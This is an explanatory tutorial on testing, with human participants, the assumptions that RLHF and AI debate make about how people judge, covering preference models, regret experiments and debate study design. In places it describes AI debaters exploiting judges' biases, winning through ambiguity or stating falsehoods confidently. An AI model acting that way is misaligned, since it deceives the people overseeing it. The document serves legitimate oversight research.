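# Testing with human participants whether people behave as alignment methods assume

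## What oversight algorithms assume about people

An oversight algorithm is a procedure that uses human judgments to train or check an AI system. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers learn a reward function from people's judgments, usually choices between two outputs, and train a model to score well on it. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Both depend on claims about human psychology. For example, RLHF usually depends on a person's choice between two answers reflecting how much they value each, and debate depends on people being able to tell which side is true after hearing both. Researchers can test these claims in controlled experiments with human participants, as they test other claims about human judgment.

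### How RLHF turns choices into a reward

The modern form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). They wanted to train software agents on tasks whose rewards were hard to write down, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and marked the clip they preferred in each pair. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to score clips so that preferred ones tended to score higher. The agent then trained to increase its scores while contractors compared new clips.

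For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. RLHF is now one part of a larger process that also includes imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers use RLHF for what a computer can't check, such as tone, style and preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

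Getting from choices to numbers takes a preference model: a formula giving the probability that a person chooses one option over another, given how much they value each. RLHF normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Each option has a hidden strength p, and a person picks A over B with probability pA / (pA + pB). Write each strength as exp(βr), where r is the option's value, divide top and bottom by exp(βrA), and the result is

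P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

The same expression describes Boltzmann rationality for two options. This model assumes that people choose the better option more often, with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference in value. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value. If β = 1 and the values differ by 0.5, exp(−0.5) is 0.607 and 1/1.607 is 0.62, so the person picks the better option 62% of the time. If the values differ by 2, the person picks it 88% of the time.

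| | rA − rB = 0.5 | rA − rB = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| β = 3 | 0.82 | 0.998 |

The formula uses only differences in value, so adding ten points to every option does not change the probability of each choice, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey of the statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Doubling every value and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a researcher cannot tell from choices alone whether a person cares a little and rarely errs or cares a lot and errs often. Standard RLHF avoids the problem by leaving β out, in effect setting it to 1.

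Training then adjusts the reward model's scores to make the total penalty across all recorded choices as small as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model scores A two points above B, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the choices. Liu and colleagues show that it relies on the same formula, so it makes the same assumptions about people.

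Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula because it predicts almost no mistakes when the difference in value is large enough, whereas real raters still make some. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater lapses, meaning that the rater answers at random without regard to the options. The prediction becomes 0.9 times the formula plus 0.05, so it can never exceed 95%. They also assumed that a clip's value is its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected in it, though people might instead judge by regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

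### How debate uses a judge's verdict

RLHF needs people who can recognise a good answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions whose answers people cannot judge. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, usually following an instruction such as to choose the system that said the most useful true thing. One system's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win as often as possible.

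Irving and colleagues use a choice of holiday as their running example of debate. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow this exchange but does not have to think of the passport problem, and nobody has to list every consideration for and against each place. If both debaters are strong, each picks the line of argument most likely to win, so the one line they play out is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. In an idealised version, where the judge is a computer program limited to quick checks, they prove that perfect play settles a far larger class of problems (the complexity class PSPACE) than the program could settle by checking a single proposed answer (NP).

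That proof assumes a judge who performs each small check correctly. When the judge is a human, their verdict is the reward, so training teaches the systems to argue honestly if honest arguments win, or to state falsehoods confidently if those win.

### Six assumptions a study can test

1. A preference exists before anyone asks about it. On this view the question reads off something already there. Survey researchers call the opposite case a non-attitude: an answer from someone who holds no opinion but wants to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the field has worked hard on how to combine people's preferences and much less on whether the answers it combines are preferences at all.

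2. The preference is stable. The same person gives the same answer to the same item next week, apart from the odd slip. Lambert traces this assumption to control engineering, where a given action in a given situation earns a fixed number. People drift, possibly even in the course of labelling a long run of examples.

3. Errors are random, not systematic. Slips do not lean towards the longer answer or the one shown first. This matters because only random errors cancel. Suppose that each of eleven people independently picks the better answer with probability 0.6; their majority is right 75% of the time, and a larger group does better still. If a shared bias pulls that probability down to 0.4, the majority is right 25% of the time, and a larger group does worse.

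4. People rank options without cycles. Nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, except by accident. The formula is in fact stricter than that. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap in value is 1 (with β = 1), and they must choose A over C 88% of the time. Someone who compares one pair on accuracy and the next on tone need not comply.

5. People share one β, and one set of values behind it. Some researchers give each annotator a separate β, but Liu and colleagues note that even this treats a person as equally reliable on every kind of prompt. Pairwise choices are also a poor instrument for sorting out who differs from whom: Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a proof that no finite set of them can identify the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

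6. For debate, a false claim is harder to defend before a human judge than a true one. Irving and colleagues put it as the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their main worry about human judges is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is already familiar and welcome, whatever its logic.

None of these assumptions is simply true or false of people in general. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the first two probably hold well enough when one answer is clearly better than the other. They expect problems with value-laden or unfamiliar questions, where they also found that annotators contradicted themselves. A person can pass every consistency test and still mislead the algorithm. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "comforting", both will look perfectly reliable even though they are rating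 different things.

### Why benchmarks do not settle the matter

Fitting the formula to data does not by itself test it, because training a reward model on people's choices produces a best-fitting set of values whether or not those people have any. The usual check is pairwise accuracy, the share of new human choices that the reward model predicts correctly. But a model that has learned a bias from the training choices will score well if the new choices contain the same bias.

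Pairwise accuracy is also insensitive to errors in the training labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped some of the labels in a public set of preference data and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers had halved by the time 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. When half the labels were wrong, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking at random, yet the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the pool grew. Because Wu swapped the labels by machine, the experiment shows how poorly pairwise accuracy detects label errors, but not how often real annotators make them.

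Existing datasets cannot test this assumption, because the commonly used ones rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. Simulated raters cannot test it either. Christiano and colleagues ran part of their work with a synthetic rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. This is a sensible way to debug an algorithm, but such a rater satisfies the assumption by design.

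Debate also assumes that people can judge arguments well. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a neural network that acted as judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether people could similarly judge arguments in ordinary language was an empirical question, and they called for experiments with human judges.

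### Putting people in the AI's place

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gave the fullest early plan for such experiments. Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using two human debaters and a human judge instead. Each experiment would test whether "the winning debate strategy" is honest for a given task and judge. If the debaters are unpractised and the honest one usually wins, the reason may only be that most people are bad at lying, which would not be true of an AI system trained for millions of rounds. Irving and Askell therefore wanted experimenters to train the debaters before measuring the judges, and they admitted that experimenters could never fully rule out a better lie that the debaters had not found.

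One hypothesis is that debate helps judges see past their own biases only if they are above a certain level of ability, and that debaters exploit the biases of judges below it. When this was proposed, nobody knew whether ordinary people were above that level, whether training could raise them to it, or whether skill in judging one subject carries over to another. To find out, experimenters need questions with known answers, plausible false alternatives, debaters who know more than the judge, and at least a few facts that the judge can check.

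"AI Safety via Debate" reports informal trials with people, which mostly showed how easily such a study goes wrong. In one game, the debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. The honest side usually won, but a judge could ruin the game by demanding as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, because human liars struggle to invent details quickly. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem.

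Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, report that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in two early controlled experiments, where debates lasted only one or two turns. They responded by running longer debates in which judges could ask questions and gave probabilities instead of just verdicts. Language models have since learned to argue in prose, so studies can now use AI debaters, but the judge still has to be a person because the studies are about how people judge debates.

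The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, now lists this kind of work among the research it wants to support through the Alignment Project, which it describes as a global fund of over £15 million. The first topic in the relevant part of its agenda, *Cognitive Science*, is systematic human error, and specifically how to collect judgments so that raters' biases and blind spots do not end up in a model that knows more about the task than they do. One suggestion is confidence weighting, which would give less weight to a rater's hesitant choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Other suggestions are to pool several raters' judgments, let raters talk first, or give them more time.

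A second group of questions concerns running whole oversight methods with human participants. Researchers at OpenAI earlier found that dishonest debaters could win by being ambiguous, and proposed cross-examination as a remedy. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which makes it harder for the opponent to change its story. UK AISI wants to know whether the benefit replicates in human experiments, though it concedes that nobody can copy a human debater's state of mind. It also asks for tests of stability, meaning whether small changes in a debate's inputs produce large changes in its outputs. In a related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures, and observe that researchers have rarely applied the large literature on biased judgment to people evaluating open-ended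 text.

### Participants, items and conditions

A second experiment by Wu illustrates a few terms from experimental psychology that recur in all these studies. Fifty people recruited online, the participants, each read pairs of AI answers and chose the better answer in each pair. Each pair is an item, meaning one thing that a participant judges. On a fifth of the trials, four per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one the participant had chosen and asked for reasons. Participants did not object on 91% of these swapped trials.

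A condition is a version of the task that the experimenter compares with another, here swapped and unswapped. The design is within-participant because every participant met both conditions. It would have been between-participant if Wu had shown swaps to half the participants and none to the rest. In a within-participant design, each person serves as their own comparison, which largely removes the effect of differences between careful and careless people, so the study usually needs fewer participants. However, one condition can affect behavior in another, because a participant who catches one swap may start looking for more. Repeated trials from one person are also not independent evidence. In Wu's 200 swapped trials, 11 people made all 18 detections.

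The task sometimes limits which study designs are possible. For example, a study might compare debate with consultancy, the usual alternative, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, possibly a wrong one, and the judge decides. A judge who has already seen a question debated cannot consider it with a consultant as if it were new. The experimenter can assign different judges to the two conditions, or have every judge work in both but on different questions.

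## Turning an assumption into a testable prediction

No single percentage can contradict the Bradley-Terry formula. If 73% of people choose answer A over answer B, a gap in value of about 1 (with β = 1) reproduces that figure exactly, and if 60% had chosen A, a gap of about 0.4 would have done so. The formula can fail only when there are more percentages to explain than values to adjust. Ten answers make 45 pairs but have only nine adjustable values, because the formula uses only the differences between values, so one value is arbitrary. Statisticians set it by convention; *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes all the values sum to zero. The percentages for nine well-chosen pairs then fix the values, and the formula predicts the percentages for the other 36, which an experiment can check.

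### Three kinds of test

A property test checks a consequence that every version of a model shares, whatever people value. For example, if value is measured in dollars, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose $2 over $1 exactly as often as they choose $12 over $11. Someone who judges amounts by proportion would choose the smaller amount more often in the second pair, and no single β would fit both rates. A defender of the model could reply that the twelfth dollar is worth less to people than the second. Testing three options together avoids this dispute, because the difference in value between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, whatever the three values are. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model therefore predicts that they choose A over C 88% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi write that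 real preferences violate both the assumption that choices depend only on differences in value and the assumption that preferences never form cycles. The assumption about cycles needs separate tests.

Pooled data can fail a property test even when every participant obeys the formula. Suppose that half the participants see a gap of 2 between A and B and none between B and C, while the other half see no gap between A and B and a gap of 2 between B and C. In the pooled data, 69% choose A over B, 69% choose B over C, and 88% choose A over C, but the formula requires 83% for the last choice given the first two. This result refutes the assumption that people share one set of values, but it is not evidence against the choice rule for any individual.

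A comparison of rivals tests which of two models gives the higher probability to the choices people made. It is usually easier to run and interpret than a property test, since both models are scored on the same noisy data. The choice of items matters a lot, because even thousands of answers cannot separate the models on items where they predict the same choice. The model that predicts better may still be a poor one.

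Absolute fit is about how much of the predictable part of people's choices a model captures. No model predicts every choice, because the same person facing the same pair may answer differently. The relevant ceiling is therefore the error that would remain for the best possible predictor using the same information, which *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls the irreducible error. The measure it proposes is

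completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − irreducible error)

A model that does no better than the naive guess scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The ceiling is hard to measure without many answers to each item, so researchers often estimate it with a flexible machine-learning model trained on the same data. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that economic models are nearly complete in some of these comparisons and fall far short in others.

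A model can also achieve high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which is high when a model rules out many patterns that could have occurred. Researchers can estimate restrictiveness by generating artificial datasets and checking how closely the model can approximate them, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes. The Bradley-Terry formula is not restrictive at all for one pair of answers but is quite restrictive for ten.

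### Why a bias can pass for a preference

All of these tests examine choices, and a choice reflects both what a person values and how the person goes wrong. Suppose that annotators tend to pick longer answers. One account is that they value only quality, v, but that length L pulls their choices off course with strength b:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(vA − vB) + b(LA − LB)]))

Another account is that people have no bias and simply like long answers, so the value of an answer is v + bL. Substituting that value into the ordinary formula gives the same expression. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish the two accounts, even though a developer would want to correct for the bias but respect the preference.

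Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always posit a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

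More observation does not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. The natural next move is to prefer the simplest explanation, and most of their paper is about why that fails too. Three absurd explanations are always available:

- the person wants nothing and just behaves this way;
- the person wants exactly whatever they do, at every moment, and is perfectly rational;
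- the person wants the opposite of whatever they do and is perfectly anti-rational.

All three are about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be, because each consists of a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. A sensible account of someone's values and biases is longer, because it would have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number, like the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Even if an observer found the sensible account, reversing both its reward and its planner would give another account that fits equally well and is almost the same length. In the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, changing the sign of β and of every value leaves each predicted probability the same.

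The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the one-line proof. An account's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on an informal idea of a reasonable language. Their claim that the sensible account is long is a conjecture backed by qualitative arguments. But the one-line proof alone shows that learning values from behaviour requires an assumption about values or rationality that does not come from the behaviour itself, which they call a normative assumption. RLHF makes a strong normative assumption when it treats β as positive and the same for everybody.

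Some biases are easier to detect than others. If people choose an answer more often when it appears on the left, the value they place on the answer can't explain the difference, because the answer is the same on both sides. Calling this a bias still assumes that people don't value choosing things on the left. That is a normative assumption, though hardly anybody would dispute it. Biases towards length, confidence or flattery are harder to detect, because people might reasonably want those features in an answer.

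### Fixing the value in advance

Experimental economists met the same difficulty in testing theories of markets. To check whether a market reaches the price a theory predicts, they need to know what the goods are worth to each trader, which they can't observe directly. Vernon Smith developed the standard remedy in seminars at Purdue University in the 1960s and later published it as induced value theory (Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*). The experimenter decides what each outcome is worth and makes it worth that to the participant, normally by paying them. A buyer might learn that the experimenter will redeem a token for $5, so buying it for $3 earns $2. The token has no other use, so the experimenter knows its value to the buyer.

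When the experimenter fixes the reward function, only the planner is unknown, so a systematic departure from the best choice reflects how people choose. In the length example, an experimenter could pay participants for picking the answer with fewer factual errors. If they still tended to pick the longer of two equally accurate answers, a liking for long answers would be a much weaker explanation, because that liking would also have to outweigh the money whenever the longer answer was less accurate.

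Induced value is itself a normative assumption, but the experimenter can partly check it. Participants must understand the values, care about them, and not care more about anything else in the task, such as relieving boredom or pleasing the experimenter. Comprehension questions test only the first condition, while tying payment to performance supports the other two. Experiments on debate use the same method when they ask questions with known answers. Because the experimenter fixes what is true, a wrong verdict has to come from the judge, the debaters or the procedure.

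The method shows how people turn a given set of values into choices. It cannot show what people want from an AI system, because the experimenter has given them values to use in place of their own. Applying the result to RLHF also requires assuming that people turn values into choices in the same way when the values are their own.

### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, applied this approach to an assumption that RLHF had carried since Christiano and colleagues: that people judge a clip of behaviour, or segment, by its partial return. For a segment of n moves that earn rewards r1 to rn,

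partial return = r1 + r2 + … + rn

The rival model is that people judge by regret, the shortfall from the best available behaviour. Write V(start) for the highest total reward obtainable from the position where the segment begins, and V(end) for the highest total still obtainable from where it finishes. When moves have no random consequences,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

A segment with only best moves has zero regret, and any mistake makes regret positive. Both models use the earlier Boltzmann form, replacing value with partial return in one and negative regret in the other.

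A small example shows how much they can differ. Knox and colleagues used a delivery game in which a van pays $1 for each move onto ordinary road and earns $50 for reaching its destination. A coin on a square adds $1 every time the van enters it, because the coin stays there. Suppose the van is five moves from its destination, with a coin on the square just behind it. The best total from here is $50 − $4 = $46. In segment A, the van drives three squares towards the destination. In segment B, it backs onto the coin, returns, and backs onto the coin again.

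| | Rewards | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A: drives on | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 49 | 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0 |
| Segment B: shuttles over the coin | 0, −1, 0 | −1 | 45 | 46 − (−1 + 45) = 2 |

Segment B's partial return is 2 higher than segment A's, so with β = 1 the partial return model predicts that 88% of people will choose B. Segment A's regret is 2 lower than segment B's, so the regret model predicts that 88% will choose A.

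Other items cannot show which model is right, however many responses are collected. If both segments begin at the same place and run to the end of the game, no reward remains to be earned and V(end) is zero for both. Partial return and regret then differ only by V(start), which is the same for both segments, so the two models give identical probabilities.

Whether people choose by partial return or by regret also matters for training. Adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't affect partial-return comparisons between segments of equal length, because both sums rise by the same amount. But adding $2 per move turns the $1 charge into a $1 payment, and the best plan is then to drive around forever. An algorithm can't infer from partial-return choices between such segments whether each move costs or earns $1. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of choices made by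 regret would be enough to determine the best behaviour.

### The experiment by Knox and colleagues

The game took place on a ten-by-ten grid. Besides roads, coins and the destination, the grid had brick surfaces that cost $2 to enter, roadblocks that cost an extra $1, and sheep. Hitting a sheep ended the trip and cost $50. Participants from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk first learned the game by driving the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then drove twice on the map used in the study. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, answering left, right, same or can't tell. Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers.

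Knox and colleagues sampled from nearly 30 million possible pairs of segments. Their sample covered a wide range of differences in partial return and in position, and deliberately included many pairs for which the two models predict opposite choices. They later added pairs of other types only to help the partial return model, because a reward function learned with that model from the original pairs had produced driving worse than random moves. Any bias from these additions would therefore work against the model Knox and colleagues proposed.

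Of the 143 people who took part, 58 failed a survey on the rules, and another 35 passed it but at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. That left 50 participants and 1,812 choices over 1,245 different pairs. Removing 65% of a sample is drastic, and Knox and colleagues set the survey's pass mark after looking at a histogram of the scores. The second exclusion also depends on the choices being studied. It probably does little to favour either model, since a $50 loss is bad by both standards, but it makes people look more consistent than they are. The researchers were surprised that allowing for lapses did not improve the fit of any model, but this may be because anyone who occasionally pressed a key at random risked removal.

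Knox and colleagues paid participants a flat $5. They described the rewards as dollars and told participants that the aim was to maximise the van's earnings, but judging well did not increase anyone's pay. The study therefore used teaching alone to induce value. This approach relies on participants adopting the van's finances as their own standard, and the survey could only confirm that they knew the rules.

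### What the choices showed

The cleanest result comes from a property test. If people judge by partial return alone, then where the segments begin and end should not affect their choices among pairs with the same difference in partial return. Knox and colleagues found two groups of such pairs with enough varied data, one with a difference of −$1 and the other with a difference of −$2. In both groups, people tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). This is evidence against the partial return model for any β and any shape of curve.

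To compare the rival models, they calculated each model's average penalty per choice, using the logarithmic penalty that reward models minimise in training. They fitted a separate β for each model, because otherwise the size of the dollar amounts would determine which model scored best. To keep chance patterns in the data from improving a model's score, they fitted β on nine tenths of the data, scored the model on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for scoring. They also fitted a more flexible model that gave V(start), partial return and V(end) separate weights.

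| Model | Average penalty | Share of the flexible model's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 0% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 50% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 83% |
| Flexible weights | 0.548 | 100% |

Regret predicts the answers better than its rival. The right-hand column, calculated here from the published penalties, gives a rough measure of completeness, with the flexible model as the ceiling. Both percentages are too high, because the flexible model is itself a simple formula and a better predictor would lower them. The true ceiling can't be estimated from these data, which contain only about one and a half answers per pair.

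Even the flexible model predicts poorly in absolute terms. Its penalty of 0.548 is what a model would receive for giving the chosen segment a probability of 58% every time. Part of the shortfall comes from how "same" answers are scored. The models cannot predict "same", so each such answer counts as half a choice for each side and receives a penalty of at least 0.693 under any model. The rest of the shortfall could be random error or structure that none of the formulas describe.

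The fitted weights suggest where some of that structure lies. With the weight on partial return set to 1, V(end) had a weight of 0.94 and V(start) a weight of −0.53. Regret requires weights of 1 and −1, and partial return requires 0 and 0. So people gave the value of the van's end state nearly the full weight that regret requires, but gave the value of its start state only about half. The difficulty of working out the best route does not easily explain this difference, because both values require the same calculation. People may pay more attention to where a segment ends.

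Later data support the same conclusion. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether training, displays or wording can make people follow a chosen preference model. Each experiment had a control group that received none of these interventions, so these groups effectively repeated the original study with new participants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also scored the models without the Boltzmann form, by counting how often people chose the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret.

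| Control group | Participants | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game, asked which segment shows better behaviour | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Delivery game, asked which path they prefer | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Space-themed game with different rewards | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

The regret model was more accurate each time, by 7 to 15 percentage points. The two smaller groups had only ten people each, and the same research team ran all the studies, so an independent replication would still be useful. The percentages also depend on which pairs the experimenters showed, so they don't measure either model's accuracy on behaviour in general.

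### How far the result reaches

The original task involved no chance, so Knox and colleagues could not tell which of two possible standards people were responding to. The first is regret, which, as defined for games of chance, measures the quality of decisions, so buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if it wins. The second is the change in expected return, which compares the van's prospects after the segment, including what it has already earned, with its prospects before, so buying a winning ticket counts as excellent. Without chance, the two are mathematically the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later separated them by adding tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. They used the new game to test whether the wording of the question could move people towards one standard or the other. With ten people per condition, neither intended shift was statistically significant.

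The reward function was also unusually easy to learn. Participants could write down what a coin or a sheep was worth. Nobody can assign such values to tact or clarity in an essay, and people may use other rules when value is vague.

The regret and partial return models both used the Boltzmann form in the main comparison. The correlations and simple agreement rates show that regret's advantage does not depend on that form. But none of these analyses tested whether the error rate falls along the curve that RLHF assumes as the difference in value grows. A different curve might fit better, whether it used regret or partial return.

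Most RLHF for language models concerns single answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the distinction between the models largely disappears in that setting. They expect it to matter more when people judge long sequences of actions. An algorithm can still work when its model describes people poorly. With enough data, Knox and colleagues obtained nearly optimal driving from either model, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is motivated by the question of why assuming partial return works so well in practice although it describes people badly.

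### Writing the hypothesis down

Before collecting data, researchers need to write four entries for a hypothesis of this kind: the assumption as the algorithm uses it, a prediction about observable choices, an observation that would refute it, and the rival explanation a critic would offer for that observation. Here are the entries for three of the assumptions discussed so far.

| Assumption | Prediction | Refuting observation | Rival explanation |
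|---|---|---|---|
| People judge behaviour by partial return | With the difference in partial return held constant, start and end positions do not affect choices | People favour segments that improve the position | Participants misunderstood the taught rewards or did not adopt them |
| Choice depends only on the difference in value | If 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, 88% choose A over C | The share choosing A over C is clearly different from 88% | The sample mixes people with different values |
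| A false claim is harder to defend than a true one | Honest debaters win more than half of debates on questions with known answers | They win half or fewer | The honest debaters were less skilled, or had no evidence the judge could check |

The rival explanation often changes the experiment's design. If mixed values could explain a departure from 88%, each participant has to judge all three pairs several times so that the experimenter can test the formula person by person. If unequal skill could explain why the honest side lost, each debater should argue the honest side on some questions and the dishonest side on others.

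The experimenter also has to specify numerically what result would refute the assumption. "Clearly different from 88%" is too vague, because 84% might be a real violation or chance variation in a small sample. The experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a departure would matter for the algorithm, and then collect enough choices to detect one of that size.

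## Designing the task and the comparison

The prediction that honest debaters win more than half of their debates does not specify who debates, what they debate about, or what the experimenter compares the result with, and these choices can change the finding. In one set of human studies, judges did 10 percentage points better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. In others, debate or something close to it made no clear difference. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the adviser used for comparison.

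### Questions with known answers

Questions whose answers are easy to check tend to be easy for the judge as well. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a 2020 report on their work at OpenAI, listed what they wanted from a debate question. Attentive judges should often get it wrong while the debaters reliably get it right. It should have one clearly correct answer for anyone who understands the problem, but no single knock-down argument. They settled on puzzles from a book called *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.)

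Several promising questions failed. One was about the odd behaviour of slinkies: videos showed the right answer, but none of the debaters could explain it. Others were underspecified, which the team noticed only when somebody tried to argue for the wrong answer and found a reasonable case for it. Writing the best possible case for the wrong answer is therefore an easy way to test a question before recruiting participants.

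In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues took their questions from an existing reading-comprehension dataset. They kept only questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and that every reader got right with unlimited time. For the false answer, they used the wrong option that earlier readers had most often called the best distractor. Even so, the debaters rated 13% of the official answers as arguable or wrong, so the best accuracy a judge could expect was about 92.5%.

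False answers need as much care as true ones, because a judge may otherwise pick the more detailed statement without following the argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology and matched the statements in each pair for length and detail, but no domain expert checked them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, started from claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. They used a language model to remove claims whose style gave away the answer or whose answer would soon go out of date, and then selected 121 by hand.

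Using only questions with known answers excludes many that people care about most. Carro and colleagues point out that topics people hold strong beliefs about, such as divisive political issues, often have no agreed truth to score against. COVID-19 claims are a compromise because people disagree about them but evidence can settle many of them.

### Giving the adviser an advantage

The experimenter also has to create or find a gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge. The cleanest way is to hide a text from the judge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could read a whole science-fiction story, while the judge saw only the question, the arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. Because the stories were fictional, judges could hardly know the answers beforehand, and in 91% of debates they began with a probability between 45% and 55%. By the end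 of a debate between people, the judge had seen an average of 3.5% of the story.

Hiding a text from the judge creates a gap in knowledge that would close if the judge could read for an hour. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that very capable AI systems will also differ from people in reasoning and creativity, and that hiding a text does not imitate those differences.

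Questions that require expertise come closer to that situation, as with the physics puzzles. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. But some judges may know things the adviser doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people chatting with a language model had beaten both unassisted people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one turn of conversation were less likely to be right. Part of the earlier success could have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model told them. That strategy needs no skill at judging arguments, and it will stop helping once models know everything the participants know.

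A third kind of gap is a mistaken belief that the judge already holds. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Carro and colleagues first asked a general question, such as whether anybody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and then a specific one about the same topic. Before the debate in their main debate condition, people with the correct general belief got 62% of the specific questions right, compared with 20% for people with the wrong general belief. With such judges, experimenters can test whether debate corrects a false belief, which may be harder than supplying a missing fact, and can count changes in both directions. Of the 92 judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, 19 moved from the false statement to the true one and four moved the other way.

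### What to compare debate with

The simplest comparison is with judges answering alone, either a separate group or the same judges before the debate. Asking the same judges before and after is easy, but the measured difference then includes the effect of anything else that happens in between, such as taking a second look at the question. When the source text is hidden, a judge alone can only guess, so almost any honest information will beat this baseline. This effect appeared in Kenton and colleagues' experiments with language models as judges, where debate beat the judge alone when the judge could not see the source text but had little or no advantage on other tasks.

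Consultancy removes only the opponent from debate, so the judge can still ask questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limit so that a round of consultancy could contain as much text as a round of debate. Debate still differs from consultancy in at least two ways, because the judge hears an objection and also watches the two sides respond to each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a condition that separates these differences, in which the judge sees the first answer and the critic's opening statement but none of the later exchange.

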